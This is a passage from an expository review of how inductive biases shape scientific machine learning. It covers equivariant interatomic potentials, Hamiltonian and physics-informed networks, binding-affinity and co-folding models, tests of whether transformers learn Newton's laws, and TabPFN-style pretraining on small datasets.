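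In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many copies of a structure a network would need in order to learn each symmetry to a resolution of 0.1 ångströms, roughly a tenth of the length of a chemical bond. Inversion, which reflects every atom through a central point, takes two copies, rotation takes about 20,000, and translation within a cube 10 ångströms wide takes about a million. Relabelling 30 neighbouring atoms takes 30!, or about 3 × 10³². Almost all current designs therefore build in translation and relabelling, and researchers mainly disagree about whether to build in rotation.

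*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) compared four model designs on up to 34 million molecular structures. When a model was large enough, its error fell in proportion to *D*^(−β), where *D* is the amount of data, so halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

| Treatment of rotation | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
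| No constraint | 0.31 | 9.4 times as much |
| Vectors that rotate with the molecule (EGNN) | 0.39 | 5.9 times |
| Distances and angles only (GemNet-OC) | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
| More detailed features that rotate with the molecule (eSEN) | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

According to these figures, the advantage of symmetry grows with dataset size. But the designs also differ in other ways. For example, GemNet-OC combines information from four atoms at a time, which may be why it scales better than EGNN despite using only invariant quantities.

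Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried penalising the model for breaking the symmetry, by comparing its predictions on five random rotations of each molecule. With the penalty, error fell slightly faster as the amount of data increased. But each example required six times as much computing, and error did not fall any faster as computing increased.

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results for NequIP, an equivariant potential, on a dataset of water structures. Versions with rotating features had lower errors than an invariant version and improved faster with more data. But rotating features also add parameters, and Creed and colleagues report that the efficiency gains often disappear when researchers control for the number of parameters.

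*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting the motion of colliding rigid objects. With ample data and the same number of computing operations, the equivariant network's error was about half as large. Its advantage grew as the training set shrank, down to roughly 370 examples. But data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network trained for thousands of passes through the data. The study covers only one task, and two networks that used the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time.

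Bigi and colleagues then showed that a network without built-in rotational symmetry can compete with equivariant models, which have it. Their largest model has 730 million parameters and was trained on three large materials databases. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed materials and false alarms, was 0.924, against 0.925 for the best equivariant model. On seven sets of molecules, a smaller version had lower energy errors than the equivariant eSEN on all of them and lower force errors on five. It trained for three times as many passes through the data as eSEN because it had to learn the symmetry from examples. For the materials benchmark, the team also averaged predictions over a grid of rotations, which imposes much of the symmetry after training.

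The computation needed for equivariance is also falling. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, report equivariant potentials that are fast and accurate even after training on extremely large datasets.

These studies disagree partly because they hold different things constant. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh mostly showed each example to the network once, which gives an unconstrained network little chance to learn the symmetry by repetition. Bigi and colleagues allowed extra passes. With ample data, the better choice therefore depends on the available computing power and the quality of the software. With little data, a team should use the symmetry in some form, and augmentation can work as well as a special architecture if the team can run the extra training.

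Augmentation gives a weaker guarantee, because the network has to learn the symmetry and may learn it only approximately. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), which evaluated 410 image classifiers, found that vision models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and that the gap was wider for out-of-distribution images.

### Conservation by design

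An interatomic potential can conserve energy exactly if the network predicts only the energy *V* and computes the forces as the negative gradient of *V*, −∂*V*/∂*r*, where *r* stands for the atoms' positions. If *V* is invariant under rotation, the forces automatically rotate with the atoms.

A Hamiltonian network applies the same idea to other mechanical systems. It learns a single function *H*(*q*, *p*), which plays the part of the total energy, where *q* is position and *p* is momentum. The motion follows from Hamilton's equations:

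$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

The learned energy then cannot change over time, because its two sources of change cancel:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=0$$

This holds for any *H*, right or wrong, apart from small errors from simulating the motion in steps. Suppose a Hamiltonian network is trained on a pendulum that swings no more than 10 degrees to either side. It could learn the energy of an ideal spring, which is almost identical to the pendulum's in that range. For swings of 90 degrees to either side, its predicted motion would still conserve the learned energy, but the period would be about 15% too short.

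The constraint is also false for systems that lose energy. If friction removes 1% of a pendulum's energy on each swing, 37% is left after 100 swings, but a Hamiltonian network predicts that all of it remains. More data cannot correct this error unless the team adds a term for friction.

A Hamiltonian network can beat an ordinary network for reasons other than energy conservation. Many Hamiltonian networks assume that *H* is *p*²/2*m* + *V*(*q*), where *m* is the mass. This fixes the relation between momentum and velocity, so the network has to learn only the forces. A fair control would give an ordinary network the same relation and let it predict the forces directly, without an energy function.

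Interatomic potentials show how a physical constraint can prevent failures that the usual test score misses. The same network can predict forces directly, which is two to three times faster, or derive them from an energy, which makes them energy-conserving. Bigi and colleagues found that models with direct forces could match or beat energy-conserving ones on test-set error and still do worse in applications, such as calculating how a crystal vibrates, which depends on how the forces change when atoms move slightly. They consider an energy-conserving model safer for these calculations, and recommend direct forces mainly for the early stage of training or in combination with energy-conserving forces.

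### Adding an equation to the loss

A physics-informed neural network takes a position *x* and a time *t* and predicts a quantity *u*, such as the concentration of a pollutant in a river. Its loss includes a penalty on the residual, the amount by which the prediction fails to satisfy the governing equation.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested this method on simple equations with known solutions. One was the convection equation, which carries a pattern along at speed β without changing its shape. For a starting pattern of sin *x*, the loss is

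$$\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i}\big(\hat u(x_i,0)-\sin x_i\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_{j}\Big(\frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial x}\Big)^2_{(x_j,t_j)}+\text{boundary term}$$

The first sum checks the starting pattern at *N*₀ points, the second checks the equation at *N*_f random points, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The boundary term makes the two ends of the pattern match. Training requires no measurements from later times.

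The method worked for small values of β, but the relative error reached almost 100% when β was above 10. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error was as high as 93%. The network was large enough to represent the right solution, but training failed to find it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that the penalty makes the loss much harder to minimise. Weakening it made training easier but led to solutions that did not satisfy the equation.

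A low loss can also be misleading, because a prediction of zero everywhere satisfies the convection equation exactly. A network could match sin *x* at the start, drop to zero almost at once and stay there. It would break the equation only during a very short period, which might contain none of the random points. The loss would then be close to zero even though the error was close to 100%.

Later work has fixed some of these failures. Krishnapriyan and colleagues cut the error by a factor of 10 to 100 in some cases, by starting with an easy equation and gradually making it harder or by training on one short stretch of time after another. *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) tested a network that learns a family of equations at once.

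| Equation | Relative error of an ordinary physics-informed network | Relative error of the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 30 | 0.573 | 0.092 |
| Reaction, with a rate of 5 | 0.984 | 0.017 |

The ordinary network's errors in this table are close to those of trivial solutions, which are constants that satisfy the equations exactly. In the convection test, which started from 1 + sin *x*, predicting 1 everywhere would give a relative error of 0.577. In the reaction test, predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

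*FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that this kind of failure is a phase that even successful training runs pass through, in which the loss is near zero but the error is still high. Its proposed remedy is to calculate with 64-bit numbers (FP64). A team that stopped training because the loss looked low enough could end up with a model still in that phase.

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, the physicist Nick McGreivy describes trying the method on equations for plasmas. After extensive tuning, he got a plausible solution to a very simple equation, but no amount of tuning worked on a slightly harder one. He reported the failure only on a conference poster. Standard solvers remain the better choice when the equation is fully known. Researchers still disagree about inverse problems, which involve inferring an unknown part of the equation, such as a coefficient, from measurements.

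An equation penalty guarantees nothing outside the region where training applied it, and inside that region the network satisfies the equation only approximately. However, computing the residual requires no measurements, so researchers can apply the equation to new conditions before they have data there. This is how the method by Wei and colleagues stayed accurate when two reacting chemicals started in unfamiliar patterns. For each new case, it keeps most of the network fixed and chooses the final-layer weights that best satisfy the equation. This problem is simple enough to solve directly, without further training.

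Wei and colleagues report out-of-distribution errors 5 to 150 times smaller than those of purely data-driven networks across several kinds of equation. They chose the architecture from 200 candidates by how well each predicted validation cases after this adjustment. The candidate with the lowest training loss did much worse than the one they chose. The method needs the right equation for the new conditions, and a team that has it could also use a standard solver.

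### Physical assumptions in models of binding strength

No simple equation gives a drug molecule's binding strength from its structure, but some physical facts about binding are certain. In *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models*, Kaminow, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested which of these facts help a network predict binding strength from the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a ligand bound to it.

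The first assumption they tested concerns energy. Binding strength depends on the difference in free energy between the bound pair and its separate parts:

$$\Delta G=G_{\text{complex}}-(G_{\text{protein}}+G_{\text{ligand}})$$

One version of the network, called Delta, predicts the three energies and combines them with this formula. Another, called Concat, processes the same three structures but learns how to combine them. A third takes only the bound complex as input. Kaminow and colleagues also compared invariant networks with equivariant ones. Binding strength does not depend on orientation, so the final prediction should be invariant, but the forces between atoms have directions, which equivariant features can represent.

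The team trained and tested these versions on the leak-proof LP-PDBBind split. The version given only the complex as input did worst. Delta did better than Concat overall, with both invariant and equivariant networks, but with fewer than about 500 training complexes, the invariant network did better with Concat. A correct constraint does not always help most when data are scarcest, possibly because it can also change how easily a network trains.

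Equivariance brought no benefit over invariance when both networks used the Delta formula, and it made training much more expensive.

Kaminow and colleagues then used data from COVID Moonshot, an open project to find drugs against the main protease, an enzyme that the COVID-19 virus needs to reproduce. The project measured IC50 values for more than 1,000 compounds, all with the same assay. The team tested the models on the newest 10% of the compounds, because a real project has to predict molecules that chemists have not yet made. They compared the two structure-based networks, both now using the Delta formula, with two models that took only the ligand as input. One used decision trees on fingerprints, and the other a network on the graph of atoms and bonds.

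None of the four models improved much until it had about 200 training compounds. With the most data, all four had an average error of about 0.5 log units, or roughly a factor of three. A prediction counted as correct if both it and the measurement fell beyond the same limit of the assay. For new compounds against one well-studied protein, including the protein's structure and the physics of binding therefore gave no clear advantage over a simple fingerprint model. The structures may also have limited the result, because the team generated them with docking software instead of measuring each one.

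The results were different when the team used the models, without further training, to predict binding to an unfamiliar protein, a protease from the Zika virus. After training on the varied proteins in PDBBind, the structure-based networks predicted better than the ligand-only network at every training set size. After training on the COVID Moonshot data alone, the three models performed about equally well, and all did better than after training on PDBBind, even though PDBBind is far larger.

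The labels are part of the explanation. Almost half of the Zika measurements were beyond the limits of the assay, as were many in COVID Moonshot but none in PDBBind. When Kaminow and colleagues scored only the measurements within the limits, all the models improved and the gap between them shrank.

The Zika result is also weak evidence for the physical constraints. A ligand-only model has to give a molecule the same prediction for every protein. In PDBBind, similar molecules often have very different labels because they bind to different proteins, and only a structure-based model can account for the difference. Its advantage could therefore come from the extra input. Comparing Delta with Concat on the Zika data would test whether the energy formula helps with an unfamiliar protein, but all the structure-based models in that experiment used Delta.

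Even when the Delta formula improves predictions, its three energies may be unrealistic, because the labels determine only the difference between them. If a network adds the same amount to the energies of the complex and the protein, its prediction does not change. A chemist who read the predicted protein energy as a physical quantity could be badly misled, even if the predicted binding strength was right.

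### When a constraint supports extrapolation

A constraint helps with new conditions if it still holds there and links the new cases to something the existing data determine. The pendulum's full equation of motion meets both requirements, because it holds at large angles and small swings determine its one unknown ratio. Energy conservation alone also holds at 90 degrees, but it leaves the shape of the energy function open, so data from small swings do not determine the motion there.

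Interatomic potentials show both ways a constraint can fail to help. Many assume that only nearby atoms affect each other. Creed and colleagues describe short-range models that make accurate predictions for a liquid but fail for its vapour and for small clusters of molecules, where distant forces matter more. A test on held-out liquid structures would not reveal this failure. More data would not help either if the important atoms lie beyond the model's range. However, some short-range models pass tests of long-range effects when that range is large enough.

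In other cases, the constraint is true but too weak to rule out inaccurate models. Creed and colleagues report that potentials trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions tend to be too soft, meaning they underestimate how steeply the energy rises when atoms move far out of place. They therefore underestimate the energy needed to create a defect in a crystal. A potential can have this fault even if it obeys rotational symmetry and conserves energy exactly. Researchers fixed the fault by adding calculations for strongly distorted structures to the training data.

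An exact symmetry can even hide a problem. Bigi and colleagues give the example of titanium atoms in a body-centred cubic arrangement, which is unstable at low temperature. The arrangement's symmetry makes the forces on every atom cancel. A program that starts there and uses an equivariant model to search for a stable structure therefore leaves the atoms in place, and the result can look like a stable crystal. Small errors in an unconstrained model push the atoms towards a more stable arrangement. The equivariant model's forces are correct, though, and researchers can detect the instability by also calculating how the crystal vibrates.

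A team should therefore test a constrained model on a property the constraint does not guarantee. For example, a plot showing that a Hamiltonian network keeps energy constant is not evidence that the predicted motion is right.

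## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the underlying law?

Researchers sometimes hope that a model will find a physical law in the data without anyone building it in. When such a model predicts very accurately, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The model predicts new cases accurately.
2. A law produces the outcomes in those cases.
3. A model could predict so accurately only by using that law or an equivalent of it.
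4. A model that has learned the law will also apply it under new conditions and to new questions.
5. The model will therefore be right there too.

Leakage or chance can undermine the first premise. The second is doubtful for outcomes such as recovery from an illness, which may follow no single law. Even if both hold, the third is false whenever another rule gives the same answers on the tested cases, as happens in underspecification. The fourth can fail because a network may compute a quantity for one task and not use it in another.

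A lone planet follows an ellipse around its star. A model can predict its path by fitting an ellipse to past positions, as Kepler did, or by using Newton's law to compute the star's pull at each moment. Both methods give the same answers until something disturbs the orbit. Suppose a spacecraft on a circular orbit fires its engine briefly and gains 10% in speed. Its new orbit reaches 1.53 times the old distance from the star and takes 42% longer. A model that uses the star's pull and the craft's current position and velocity predicts the new orbit immediately, but a model that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions gets it wrong because most of those positions belong to the old orbit.

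### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the argument by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million sequences of planets' positions from simulated solar systems. Pretraining data were plentiful, at 20 billion tokens, or about 180 for each of the network's 109 million parameters. On solar systems it had not seen, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that predicted no movement.

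The team then fine-tuned the network, training it further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, the network received the true force at 1% of the positions and predicted the rest poorly.

Next, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a larger set of simulated orbits. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that matches a set of numbers, to look for the law behind the model's predictions. They did this for five samples of orbits and got five different formulas, three of which did not contain the distance *r*. One formula was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

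These formulas are poor evidence of what the network computes internally, because the search returns a formula for any set of predictions, however bad. But the search did find Newton's law all five times when the team applied it to an oracle, a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and used the two most similar training cases.

The oracle had an advantage because the transformer saw only positions. In these simulations a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so no model could infer the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two labelled points from every test orbit, so only the distance was left to vary. They also pretrained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression again gave a nonsensical law, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

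### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that follow from Newton's laws. To test for the laws more generally, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe, which examines how a pretrained model extrapolates from a few examples. The researcher first has to name the state, the set of variables that the law depends on. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe then has three steps:

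1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the label is a different simple function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new inputs and compare their predictions for pairs of inputs.

If the model extrapolates from the state, two inputs with nearly the same state should get nearly the same prediction from every copy. For inputs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, the orbit experiment measured this agreement as

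$$I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat f_D(x_i)-\hat f_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

where *f̂*_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset *D*. The team compared the result with the same measure for an oracle that knew the state. The two disagreed badly. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a board game whose state is the position of the pieces. A transformer pretrained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same design without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained network tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which it does not need to tell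 apart to predict legal moves.

Pretraining still helped with new tasks that depend on the board. When the team trained both networks to say which colour had more pieces, the pretrained network was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for the one without pretraining. A model can therefore learn much that is useful for other tasks without developing an inductive bias towards the full state. The probe is also of little use when nobody knows the law, because it can only test for a state that the researcher has already specified.

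### Why one network fits ellipses and another represents forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure to three design choices. They used a simpler setting, with a single planet and a star whose mass never changed.

The first choice was how to represent positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of 768 random numbers to be adjusted in training, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover the true coordinate from the trained lists, and found an R² (the share of variance explained) of only 0.86. Points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot accurately compute distances, or a force that depends on the square of the distance.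 More data improved the representation, but in a small test with sine waves, doubling the number of bins meant that about 2.2 times as much data was needed to reach the same quality. Entering the coordinates as continuous numbers avoids the problem.

Continuous coordinates introduced a new problem. Each predicted position becomes an input for the next prediction, so small errors build up, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact, so the network learned to correct imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues rejected them after trying them.

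The network now predicted well, but it still represented ellipses better than forces, as measured by how well a linear formula could recover each from the network's internal activations. That changed when Liu and colleagues shortened the context window, the number of past positions the network can use.

| Context window | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
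| 100 positions | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's law because, over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}$$

where *M* is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. A network that sees only two positions has no long arc to which it could fit a curve.

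Continuous coordinates and noisy training require little prior knowledge, only that nearby positions are alike and that small input errors should not matter much, which is true of many physical systems. The short window requires the stronger assumption that the next position depends only on the current position and velocity. Liu and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, but they chose a window of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation. A researcher who did not know it might choose the window by prediction error, and would then wrongly pick a longer one. Longer windows predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise.

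Using two positions also requires the star's mass to be fixed. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of the sun, so a network would need at least three positions to work out the pull.

The two studies also measured different things. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network does with a new task, whereas Liu and colleagues' R² of 0.999 means only that the force can be read from the activations. By the equation above, the force is proportional to **r**ₜ₊₁ − 2**r**ₜ + **r**ₜ₋₁, so it could be read from any layer that holds both the inputs and an accurate prediction, however the network made that prediction. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

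### Proteins that should no longer bind

Physics rules out some positions for a drug molecule in a protein, even though no formula as short as Newton's gives the right one. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) used such cases to test AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. These co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with its ligand, the molecule that binds to it. They can be very accurate. On one benchmark, AlphaFold3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured position without being told the binding site, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

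The team began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP and ran detailed physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would still bind.

| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Time bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All placed the ATP roughly correctly |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All kept it in much the same position |
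| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Two left it entirely inside the pocket, and the other two still favoured that area |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | All left it in the original site, in several cases with overlapping atoms |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models because the simulations suggest that ATP would often still bind. The models' predictions for the other two replacements are much harder to defend.

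The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP but not the complex the team used for a second protein, MEK1. Three of the four models still predicted almost the same ligand position in MEK1 after every replacement. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had failed even on the unaltered protein. The team then tested AlphaFold3 on the 285 complexes of CASF-2016. After each kind of replacement, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% were within 2 ångströms of the measured position for the unaltered proteins, compared with 42% to 52% for the altered ones.

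Changing the ligand gave more varied results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, blocking the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place. In simulation, unmodified glucose was bound 91% of the time, compared with 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and never with three or more. As methyl groups were added, AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket, and Boltz-1 did so even more gradually. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, although in their own simulation the molecule was still bound most of the time at that stage.

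In another test, they replaced the negatively charged end of ATP with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. With three such groups, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out, while the other two models hardly moved it.

### What the altered proteins can prove

In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that co-folding models are meant for pairs known to bind, so they should not be expected to recognise pairs that do not. That is a fair description of their purpose, but the models could have placed the ligand elsewhere on the protein's surface. Another reviewer argued that the models rely on comparisons with related proteins, which barely change when a few amino acids are altered. Masters and colleagues replied that Chai-1 has the same weakness without using such comparisons. The second reviewer also wanted the study to consider only predictions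 with confidence above 90, but fewer than 5% of the unaltered CASF complexes reached that level, even though about 80% of the predictions were right.

A more serious limitation is that nobody had measured whether the altered proteins bind. The evidence comes from simulations, and physical methods that need less computation gave different results. When the team used a standard docking program, it placed glucose with three methyl groups within 1.1 ångströms of the original position, but ordinary glucose 13.8 ångströms from it. A program whose scoring formula includes physics can therefore fail this kind of test too.

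Evidence from real mutations is mixed. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy in predicting measured changes in shape, especially for mutations with large effects. Boltz-2 did better at predicting binding strength. In *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states*, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.81 with measured strengths, compared with 0.53 for the best simple baseline, each inhibitor's average strength. Its predictions also broadly followed the shifts that mutations caused. But Bret and colleagues found that Boltz-2 divided compounds into active and inactive the same way after they mutated key parts of the binding site, and sometimes even after they swapped in a different protein.

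Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, found signs of both physics and memorisation by mapping the structures Boltz-2 can generate, including very rare ones. For the protein p38α, Boltz-2 put one ligand in the main pocket with a probability of 99.97%. When Hasyim added a second ligand that occupies this pocket, the first moved to another pocket with a probability of 99.99%. Real crystals show the same arrangements, but the training data included such crystals. For chignolin, a tiny protein that is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, Boltz-2 gave a probability of 0.0025% for leaving the folded state. The experimental structure of chignolin shows the folded shape, so a model can reproduce that shape without learning how stable it is.

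### When accurate prediction is enough

Many uses of a model do not require it to have learned a mechanism. An astronomer predicting an undisturbed planet's position next year is better off with Liu and colleagues' long-window network, which fits ellipses, than with the one that represents forces. A biologist predicting the structure of an ordinary protein with a known ligand can reasonably rely on AlphaFold3's record with similar complexes. If the new cases come from the same range as the test cases, the third and fourth premises are unnecessary, because in-distribution error already indicates how well the model will predict them.

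Scientists often use a model to find out what a change would do. For example, a chemist may want to know how adding a methyl group to a ligand would affect its binding. A co-folding model that predicts the same binding pose however the chemist modifies the ligand can't help them decide whether to add the group, even if it predicts most known complexes correctly.

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, accepts that testing outcomes is enough when a model will be used on the kind of data it was validated on, but argues that scientific claims need more because they usually extend to untested conditions. He had AI agents write and run their own analyses to find a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of light at a detector in simulated ice. In seven of the 28 runs (20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models), he found that the agent's result held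 up on its own data but its explanation was wrong or overstated.

In three of these runs, the agent measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed the difference to a sharper initial burst from electrons, but muons had the larger share in the first nanosecond, 0.37 against 0.17. Electrons scored higher because their events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late photons stretched the total duration, so most of the light fell in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were similar, both averages were 0.51 and the measure no longer separated the two particles.

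Eulig proposes a check that needs only the agent's stated claim, not the rest of its reasoning. A reviewer turns the explanation into a prediction about which quantity should be larger under a condition that the agent did not use as support, then looks up or simulates the answer. This exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. He found the other three only by calculating a better measure that he already knew, which would not be possible for a real discovery. He also designed the checks after finding the errors and judged every run himself, so the study cannot show how many errors the checks would catch in new work.

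A check can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm it. Kepler's ellipses would pass a check on any undisturbed orbit, however large, and would fail only when something such as an engine burn changed the orbit.

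## Can pretraining on other data make up for a small dataset?

Pretraining can make up for a small dataset if the other data share the patterns that matter for the new task. The other data may be real or simulated, and researchers often fine-tune the pretrained model on their own small dataset. Like a physical constraint, pretraining gives the model an inductive bias. Because this bias is learned from data, it can include regularities that nobody has written down as an equation.

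### Why fine-tuning a large model need not overfit

In linear regression with more features than examples, gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. If training starts from pretrained weights *b*₀ instead, it finds the exact fit closest to *b*₀, because the same argument applies to the difference between the final weights and *b*₀. Hastie and colleagues' formula for isotropic features therefore still holds if the squared distance between *b*₀ and the true weights β replaces *r*²:

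$$\text{excess error}=\|\beta-b_0\|^2\Big(1-\frac1g\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{g-1}\qquad (g>1)$$

The chemistry team has 6.8 features per molecule. With the same noise as before (σ² = 0.25), its model's error on new molecules from the same source depends heavily on the starting point.

| Starting weights | Squared distance from the true weights | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained on a closely related task | 0.1 | 0.13 |
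| Pretrained on an unrelated task | 2 | 1.75 |

All three models have 2,048 weights and fit the 300 labels exactly. The third has an excess error above 1, so it does worse than a model that ignores the molecules, whose excess error is 1. If the team had more molecules than features, the data would determine every weight and the starting point would no longer matter. Pretraining therefore has the most influence, good or bad, when data are scarce.

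This argument is only approximate for neural networks. Teams often keep the weights close to their starting values by taking small steps, stopping early or training only the last layer, all of which act as regularisers.

*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* shows that fine-tuning can work with very little data. It held seven groups of similar protein pockets out of training, then fine-tuned the binding model GEMS on 25 complexes from each group. Although GEMS had about 40,000 parameters for each of those complexes, the average correlation between predicted and measured binding strength rose from 0.470 to 0.537. Adding features from ATOMICA, a model pretrained on about two million molecular structures without binding labels, raised the averages to 0.498 before fine-tuning and 0.550 after. But the benefit varied by group. Fine-tuning raised GEMS's correlation from 0.236 to 0.620 in one group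 and lowered it from 0.609 to 0.563 in another. Even the best average was far below the 0.81 that the same models reached on the standard benchmark.

### Learning from synthetic tables

The strongest case for pretraining on small datasets comes from TabPFN, a network for tables of data that the company Prior Labs now develops. It learns from artificial tables and can make predictions for a real one without any fine-tuning. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes how developers pretrain such a network:

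1. They draw a random data-generating process from a prior, a distribution over processes that they have designed. A typical process computes each column from other columns, using random functions and noise.
2. They generate a table from the process and divide its rows into a context, which keeps its labels, and test rows, whose labels they hide.
3. They adjust the network's parameters so that it gives the hidden labels a higher probability.
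4. They repeat this with new tables. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the total for TabPFN at about 130 million.

A scientist gives the network the labelled rows of a real table together with the new cases. The network predicts the new cases in one pass without changing its parameters, so it cannot overfit by adjusting millions of them to 300 labels.

During pretraining, the network receives the context *D* but not the process φ that produced it. To minimise its average loss, it has to average over all the processes that could have produced *D*, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Pretraining therefore pushes its output towards the Bayesian prediction

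$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid D)\,d\varphi$$

Suppose a prior contains two equally common kinds of table. Molecules with a certain fragment bind 80% of the time in the first kind and 50% of the time in the second. A team tests five molecules with the fragment, and all five bind. The probability of this is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, for the first kind and 0.5⁵, or 0.03, for the second, so there is now a 91% probability that the team's table is of the first kind. The predicted probability that a sixth molecule with the fragment binds is 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.5, or 77%, whereas a model that relied only on the five labels might predict 100%.

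The prior also limits what the network can learn. Even if every molecule with the fragment binds, the prediction in this example can never exceed 80%, however many molecules the team tests. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduced a newer group of such models in November, makes the more general point that the method works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior.

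### How well TabPFN works

The size limits have grown quickly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists the largest tables on which each version achieved leading results.

| Version | Rows | Features | Parameters for classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million |
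| TabPFN-3 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 53 million |

For small scientific datasets, the limit on features often matters more than the limit on rows. The chemistry team's 2,048 features slightly exceed TabPFN-2.5's limit but are well within TabPFN-3's.

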